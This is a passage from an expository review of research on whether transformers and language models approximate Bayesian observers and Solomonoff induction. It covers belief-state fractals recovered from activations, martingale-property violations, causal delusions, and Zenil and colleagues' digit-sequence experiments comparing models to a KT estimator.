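The three probabilities add up to 1, so we can plot each belief as a point in a triangle. The beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern with similar detail at every scale. In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the letters of such a process, without showing it the hidden states. They recorded its activations, the numbers it calculates between input and output, and searched for a linear formula that converts them into the observer's three probabilities. The plotted results reproduced the fractal in considerable detail.

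For this process, the probabilities of the next letter already determine the belief, so the pattern might reflect only the network's next-letter predictions. Shai and colleagues therefore also tested the process that emits two random bits followed by their XOR. An observer who knows which random bit is next gives it a probability of 1/2 in either case, but expects different things afterwards depending on whether it is the first or the second. The network's activations also distinguished such beliefs, with the information spread over several layers. Distances between the fitted points matched differences between beliefs much more closely than differences between next-bit predictions.

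Bayesian updating normally processes one observation at a time, whereas attention combines all the earlier items at once. In 2025 Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues studied how transformers handle this difference on the same family of three-state processes. They found that attention performs a partial Bayesian update in parallel. The resulting patterns are related to the exact beliefs but not identical to them, and the researchers could explain the differences by the architecture's limits.

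These results show that next-item training can produce something very close to a Bayesian observer's beliefs, but they cover only small networks and processes with a handful of hidden states. Recovering a belief from the activations with a linear formula shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To establish that it does, researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect on the network's predictions.

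### A consequence of Bayesian updating that language models violate

For a large language model, nobody can write down the mix of tasks or calculate the exact Bayesian prediction, but researchers can still test properties that every Bayesian prediction must have. For example, when the order of the data doesn't matter, as with repeated flips of one coin, the current prediction must equal the prediction the observer expects, on average, to make after the next observation.

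In the coin example, the probability of heads after three heads is 4/5. Another head would raise it to 5/6, and a tail would lower it to 4/6. The average is

4/5 · 5/6 + 1/5 · 4/6 = 4/5,

which equals the current prediction. This is called the martingale property. Now suppose a model also predicts 0.8, but would change to 0.9 after a head and 0.7 after a tail. The average is 0.86. No prior over coin biases can produce these predictions, because the model expects to become more confident of heads without yet having any reason to.

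Falck and colleagues tested several language models for this property in 2024 and found systematic violations. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only for a network with the lowest possible loss, and that real networks have limited capacity and are imperfectly trained. This reply is correct, but it weakens the theory as a description of language models. The theory doesn't yet predict how far real networks should depart from Bayesian behaviour, so it is hard to name a result that would count against it.

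Another explanation is that a language model may not treat the data as independent flips of a single coin. If its predictions assume that the coin repeats its previous face 98% of the time, then after a head it gives the next flip a 98% chance of heads and the one after that 96.08%. A perfect Bayesian with that hypothesis would also violate the property, because the order of the flips matters. If researchers tell a model that the flips are independent and it still violates the property, then it isn't updating as a Bayesian who believed them would, but it could be updating as a Bayesian with other hypotheses.

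Correct updating on recorded data can also mislead a network that has to act. Suppose a network learns from records of experts who know which of two doors hides the gold and always open that one. If the network then opens a door at random and updates on that choice as if an expert had made it, it assigns probability 1 to the gold being behind that door, although the real probability is 1/2. Pedro Ortega and colleagues call this a causal delusion. An agent can avoid it by updating only on the results of its actions, not on the actions themselves.

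### Does the structure come from the training data?

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) object more generally to the comparison with Solomonoff induction. They point out that log loss rewards a network for reproducing whatever distribution it trains on and does not weight programs by their length. If people choose the training data carefully, much of the structure the network learns comes from their choices.

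They describe this selection with a formula. If the original data have distribution P and people multiply the share of each example x by w(x), then the network trains on

P_w(x) = w(x) · P(x) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An unrestricted network with the lowest loss reproduces P_w exactly. For example, suppose 1% of the documents on the web contain computer code, and a company includes each of them ten times. Code then makes up about 9% of the training documents, and the network starts each new document with a prior of 9% that it will contain code. The loss didn't determine that number.

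This is the log-loss proof again, so both sides agree that the prior comes from the training data, but they draw different conclusions. Grau-Moya and colleagues conclude that training on random programs should lead towards Solomonoff induction. Zenil and colleagues answer that the program generator then supplies the preference for short programs and deserves the credit. Their account of the prior's source is fair, but it doesn't count against the claim that the trained network approximates a universal predictor.

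Ordinary language models are a harder case, because nobody samples their training text from a universal machine. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a very large and varied collection of text, code and mathematics is "approximately universal", though strongly biased towards human interests. They concede that no such collection covers the outputs of all programs. The theorem about sampling programs requires every possible program to have a positive probability, so it doesn't apply to such a collection.

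Wan and Mei instead build a family of programs from a trained language model, each containing the information needed to decode a given text from the model's predictions. A lower loss makes these programs shorter, so they contribute more to the probability that Solomonoff induction gives the text. Zenil and colleagues accept the construction but note that this contribution is only part of the total. Suppose the model's programs contribute 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and all other programs contribute 2⁻⁹⁰. Improving the model until its programs contribute 2⁻⁹⁵ makes their contribution 32 times larger but increases the total by only about 3%. The model's predictions are guaranteed to resemble Solomonoff induction's only if its programs make up most of the total, which Wan and Mei assume without proving.

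Zenil and colleagues also think that compression is weak evidence, because a method can compress data by exploiting repetition and frequencies without finding the rule that generated the data. In one experiment, they chose 48 simple rules and showed several predictors the first 16 bits that each rule produced. Context tree weighting had a much lower log loss on the next bit (0.81) than a small transformer (6.89). But both got only 54% of the following 64 bits right, which is little better than chance. A mixture of the rules that fit the 16 bits got 65% right when it gave shorter programs more weight, and 75% when it weighted every rule equally.

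The mixtures had a large advantage because their lists of candidates included the correct rule. The transformer had only 16 bits to learn from and no earlier training on other tasks, so the experiment doesn't test in-context learning. The mixtures succeeded even with equal weights, which counts against attributing their advantage to a preference for short programs.

Zenil and colleagues therefore measured language models directly. They listed 177,591 simple rules for generating sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2, such as repeating a block of up to five digits. They mixed these rules, weighting each by its program length, to get a computable stand-in for Solomonoff induction. They also included the KT estimate, which predicts each digit from how often it has appeared, with a weight of 1/10. The mixture's total loss on any sequence can therefore exceed KT's by at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits,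 by the mixture bound.

They then gave sequences of digits to 26 versions of openly available language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. After 24 digits, every model had exceeded the limit on its worst sequence. The best model trailed KT by 4.5 bits, the median by 36.5 and the worst by 128.

The limit of 3.32 bits comes from the researchers' choice to give KT a weight of 1/10. A Bayesian that gave KT a weight of 1/1,000 could trail it by 10 bits, and a model trained on human text has no obvious reason to give random digits a weight as high as 1/10. Whether the gap stops growing matters more than its size. On sequences of 256 digits, the three models closest to the limit settled at gaps of between 7 and 13 bits, as a Bayesian with a smaller weight on KT would. Three others kept falling further behind, though more slowly as the sequence went on. Even for the model whose gap grew fastest,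 doubling the length made the gap only about 1.5 times larger, so the gap per digit still shrank.

Zenil and colleagues also trained a small network on the listed rules, and it did 112 bits worse than KT. They present this as a failure of training on log loss, but the test sequences included random digits, which almost none of the listed rules would produce. A perfect Bayesian that considered only those rules would give most random sequences a probability of zero, so its loss on them would be infinite. Given the log-loss proof, we should expect a large gap on such sequences for a network that was never trained on noise.

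The same problem affects a further test of whether any weighting of the listed rules could account for the language models' predictions. No weighting could in 80 of 91 measurements, and the other 11 were too noisy to decide. As Zenil and colleagues acknowledge, any model that considers possibilities outside the list would fail this test. A language model trained on text containing dates, prices and telephone numbers should consider many such possibilities.

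The measurements also depend on how the researchers presented the digits. They placed each model on a scale where 0 means that its losses depend on program length as the mixture's do, and 1 means that its losses resemble KT's. One model with 12 billion parameters scored 2.47, but −1.74 when the researchers put a space after each digit. They also ignored any probability the models gave to continuations other than the three digits, which for one model was as much as 83%.
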